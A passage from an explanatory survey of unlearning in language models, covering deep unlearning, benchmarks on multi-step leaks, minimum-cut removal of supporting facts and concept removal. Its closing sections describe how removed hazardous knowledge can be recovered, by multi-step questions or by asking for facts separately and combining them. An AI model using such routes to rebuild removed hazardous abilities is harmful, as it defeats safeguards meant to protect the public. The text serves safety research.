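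Forgetting the relation *child* removes fact 1 and the first rule, but keeps facts 2, 3 and 4. Anyone who knows the rule from elsewhere can then deduce fact 1 again, much as a definition can restore a forgotten concept. Deep unlearning assumes that everyone knows the rules, and removes facts until the target can no longer be deduced with them. In this respect it is closer to contraction than to forgetting, and the set of facts left after a minimal removal corresponds to a remainder.

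### What it costs to remove one fact

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on invented people so they could control which facts the models learned. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, has 100 people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces, and 48 rules about families. They trained GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on the facts. All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with each of four methods.

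*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the target text less likely. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also makes the text less likely, but limits how far the model can move from the original. The *task vector* method overtrains a copy of the model on the target text, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction to the change in the copy. *Who's Harry Potter* uses such a copy to lower the probability of particular words as the model generates text.

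No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Among settings with a recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, with gradient ascent on Llama2-7b. On Llama3-8b, the best was 0.74, with NPO. Models that unlearned a single fact this thoroughly therefore lost, on average, more than a fifth of their other facts. Accuracy fell most for facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, it stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was about 0.6 for family relationships.

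Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss, so most of the loss came from removing the other facts that deep unlearning has to remove, which can number more than ten. The loss from complete deep unlearning is probably greater, because the target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8.

Two features of the test could make the methods look worse than they are. First, finding the removal set that a method has covered best is NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues used a randomised search. It found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts, but if it missed some, the true recall could be higher. Second, one of the dataset's rules makes a person's son-in-law their child, so a method has to block some deductions that a careful reader would reject.

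### Questions that take several steps

Real models store facts that nobody has listed in advance, and people can ask about them in many ways. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a benchmark that measures separately whether a model still answers direct questions about a removed fact, whether reasoning still reveals it, and what else the model has lost. They took facts from Wikidata and ConceptNet, two public knowledge graphs. They used only direct questions during unlearning, then tested the model with paraphrases, reversed questions, and questions that take two or three steps as well. To measure other losses, they asked about distant facts on the same subject, such as a person's birthplace when the removed fact was an award.

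The table shows results for facts from Wikidata. In the three columns on forgetting, 1 means that the model's reply contains none of the right answer. In the last column, 1 means that the model answers fully. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, combines NPO with further training on related facts that the model should keep.

| Model and method | Forgetting: direct questions | Forgetting: reversed questions | Forgetting: several steps | Other facts kept |
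|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NPO's forgetting score drops from 0.635 on direct questions to 0.209 on reversed ones, so testing only direct questions is not enough. NEDS does much better on forgetting, but the model keeps fewer of its other facts. On Mistral, NPO already works well on questions with several steps, and NEDS is weaker on reversed ones. Mistral often failed questions with several steps before unlearning, when its forgetting score on them was already 0.582, so unlearning explains only part of the 0.999. The scores in the last column rose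 after unlearning in three of the four cases, so they cannot measure preserved knowledge alone. The training may also have changed the form of the answers.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different forms of reasoning. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They used a language model to turn simple facts into questions that each follow one of six patterns of inference. *Forget quality* is the percentage by which the number of correct answers falls after unlearning. The table gives it for the task vector method on two of the models.

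| Pattern | Form | What the question requires | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | | recalling the fact | 59.0 | 69.0 |
| Hypothetical syllogism | from A → B and B → C, infer A → C | chaining two facts | 63.5 | 76.8 |
| Modus ponens | from A → B and A, infer B | applying a general rule to a case | 52.7 | 65.0 |
| Leibniz's law | from x = y and A(x), infer A(y) | recognising something under another name | 39.8 | 57.7 |
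| Conjunctive composition | from x ∈ A and x ∈ B, infer x ∈ A ∩ B | finding what meets several conditions | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | from A ∨ B and ¬A, infer B | ruling out the alternatives | 34.9 | 31.6 |
| Modus tollens | from A → B and ¬B, infer ¬A | reasoning back from a false consequence | 27.6 | 52.1 |

Earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions mostly used chains of facts (the second row). Here the method does better on chains than on direct questions, so a test with only these two would not show its weakness when the model reasons by elimination or backwards. But no pattern is hardest for every method. Attention shifting, a newer method that draws the model's attention away from key words, had a forget quality of 71.0 on Llama for elimination but −54.8 for modus ponens. A negative value means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before.

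Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the lost answers without giving the models any new information. Much of the seemingly forgotten knowledge came back, often more easily through multi-step questions. No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and undamaged reasoning. On the Wikidata facts, for example, one method reached 93.0% forget quality on Llama and resisted recovery well, but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. Language models also checked the questions and judged the answers, so some errors may have remained.

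Some of these "leaks" are conclusions that logical forgetting would preserve. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. If we forget the name of the country in a logical theory, "he is a national of some country in North America" remains. Deep unlearning does not require removing the continent either, because it looks for facts that imply the nationality, and the continent is only a consequence of it. Whether to remove that consequence too depends on what the developer wants to protect.

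### Cutting the paths to a fact

To unlearn a fact deeply in a real model, a developer has to find the facts that support it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, propose a method for this called DUMIC. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it works as follows:

1. *Search.* Ask the model for facts about Ron, then about the people and things in its answers, and look for chains of facts that lead to Ginny. To find more chains, DUMIC also decodes names from the model's internal numbers that do not appear in its answers.
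2. *Select.* Use a language model to judge whether the facts in each chain together imply the target, and drop chains that do not. Then keep the facts that the original model knows with enough confidence.
3. *Sever.* Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, and unlearn these facts along with the target. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

The last step is a *minimum cut*. Suppose one chain runs through the father, Arthur, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 for its two facts, and another through the mother, Molly, with 0.6 and 0.7. (These numbers are our own.) The minimum cut removes the 0.8 fact and the 0.6 fact, whose confidences add up to 1.4, whereas those of all four facts add up to 3.0. Confidence only roughly measures how much is lost by removing a fact, because a fact that the model is sure of may still be of little use to anyone.

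Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, two models from 2026, using facts from Harry Potter. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. The table shows the results with gradient ascent. The first score for each model is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if all are broken. The second score is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answered the same way as before.

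| Facts to unlearn | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Removing every supporting fact changed all of Gemma's answers about nearby facts and reduced its score on a general reasoning test from 0.814 to zero. The minimum cut avoided this but left many chains largely intact. On Qwen, the minimum cut broke nearly as many chains as full removal did, with slightly less damage. The trade-off was better with a version of NPO that also trains on facts to keep. With this version, the minimum cut raised Qwen's score for broken chains from 0.555 to 0.883, while the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same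 fell only from 0.948 to 0.891.

These scores are averages over chains, but a single surviving chain is enough to deduce the target. In the reference graph for Qwen, targets have an average of about 32 supporting chains, so a score of 0.926 does not show that any particular target is safe. The method can cut only the chains it finds. On Gemma, its search found at least one valid chain for 93% of the targets, but it found 1,376 chains in all, compared with 2,794 from a search of the reference graph. The results also got worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well.

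### Removing a concept

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart to forgetting a concept. It defines a concept as an entity, such as a person or an event, together with all the triples in which it is the subject or the object. After unlearning, the model must not produce any of these triples unless the prompt already contains it. If the concept is Harry Potter and someone asks who defeated Voldemort, the answer "Harry Potter" breaks the requirement.

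Nobody can check this for every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues use two kinds of test. *Node* tests describe the entity and ask for its name. *Edge* tests give the name and a relation, such as "studied at", and ask for the missing part.

The method uses the model's own knowledge to decide what to remove. The model writes triples and explanatory sentences about the entity, and further training makes these less likely. The method renews the triples in every round so that later rounds can catch facts that earlier ones missed.

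Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 30 real people. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the share of correct answers about the target to zero in both kinds of test. The model still passed 69.8% of the node tests and 84.0% of the edge tests about other people that it had passed before. Ordinary gradient ascent on encyclopaedia texts also reached zero for the target, but the model then passed only 9.3% and 12.4% of the tests about other people, respectively. The triples that the model wrote covered only 38% of the target facts it knew, so the training evidently also suppressed facts that the triples did not cover. When the researchers supplied a list of relations to ask about, coverage rose to 88%, and the model kept more of what it knew about other people.

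This falls short of forgetting a concept in several ways. A named person corresponds to an individual in an ontology, and the method has no counterpart for a class such as Hazardous, which can apply to things nobody has listed. The definition covers only facts one link away, so it does not address conclusions that take several steps. It also does not require the model to keep conclusions that can be stated without the name. If Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts and defeated Voldemort, forgetting his name leaves "someone who studied at Hogwarts defeated Voldemort". Concept unlearning allows the model to keep this conclusion, but training against both facts may well remove it. Finally, the definition leaves out knowledge of how to do things, such as how to make a bomb, which Yamashita and colleagues defer to future work.

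A case study by Tan and Gong comes closer to forgetting a class. They try to remove narrow categories, such as a breed of dog or a model of car, from CLIP, a system that matches images with text. For example, CLIP should no longer recognise a pointer as a pointer, but should still recognise it as a dog. Forgetting Pointer in an ontology would likewise preserve the conclusion that a particular pointer is a dog. Tan and Gong found that they could use existing unlearning methods for this, but the results left room for improvement. They tested image recognition, so the study does not show whether a model can lose a class from its reasoning in text.

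### Harmless facts that add up to a hazard

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can reliably control hazardous abilities. They argue that after a model has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis, it may reconstruct the ability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept, or even find a different route to a harmful substance. For facts and rules, the core of this objection follows from the definition of deep unlearning.

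The strongest reply is that the supporting facts do not all have to remain. Each route to the hazard depends on every fact along it, so removing one fact from each route is enough, and the developer can choose facts with few other uses. To express this formally, we can give infinite weight to every fact that legitimate users need. A set of facts with finite total weight whose removal blocks every route then exists exactly when every route contains at least one fact that those users can do without. The objection is therefore decisive only if some route consists entirely of facts that must stay.

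DUMIC partly supports this reply. Removing a few supporting facts weakened the routes to a target, often with much less damage than removing them all. But the test concerned relationships between fictional characters. A hazardous ability can also depend on quantities, procedures and practical judgement, which triples of this kind do not capture. The developer would also have to find every route, including those nobody has used yet, and DUMIC's search missed many chains even among well-documented facts.

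Another reply is that a model may retain all the facts on a route without being able to combine them. That inability would protect against a user who asks only for the final answer, but not against one who asks for each fact separately and combines them, which is the attack Wu and colleagues have in mind. A user can also supply a missing fact in the prompt and have the model deduce the rest. Deep unlearning does not cover this case, because it is defined only in terms of what follows from the facts the model retains. Cutting a route at a fact that anyone can look up would therefore give little protection.
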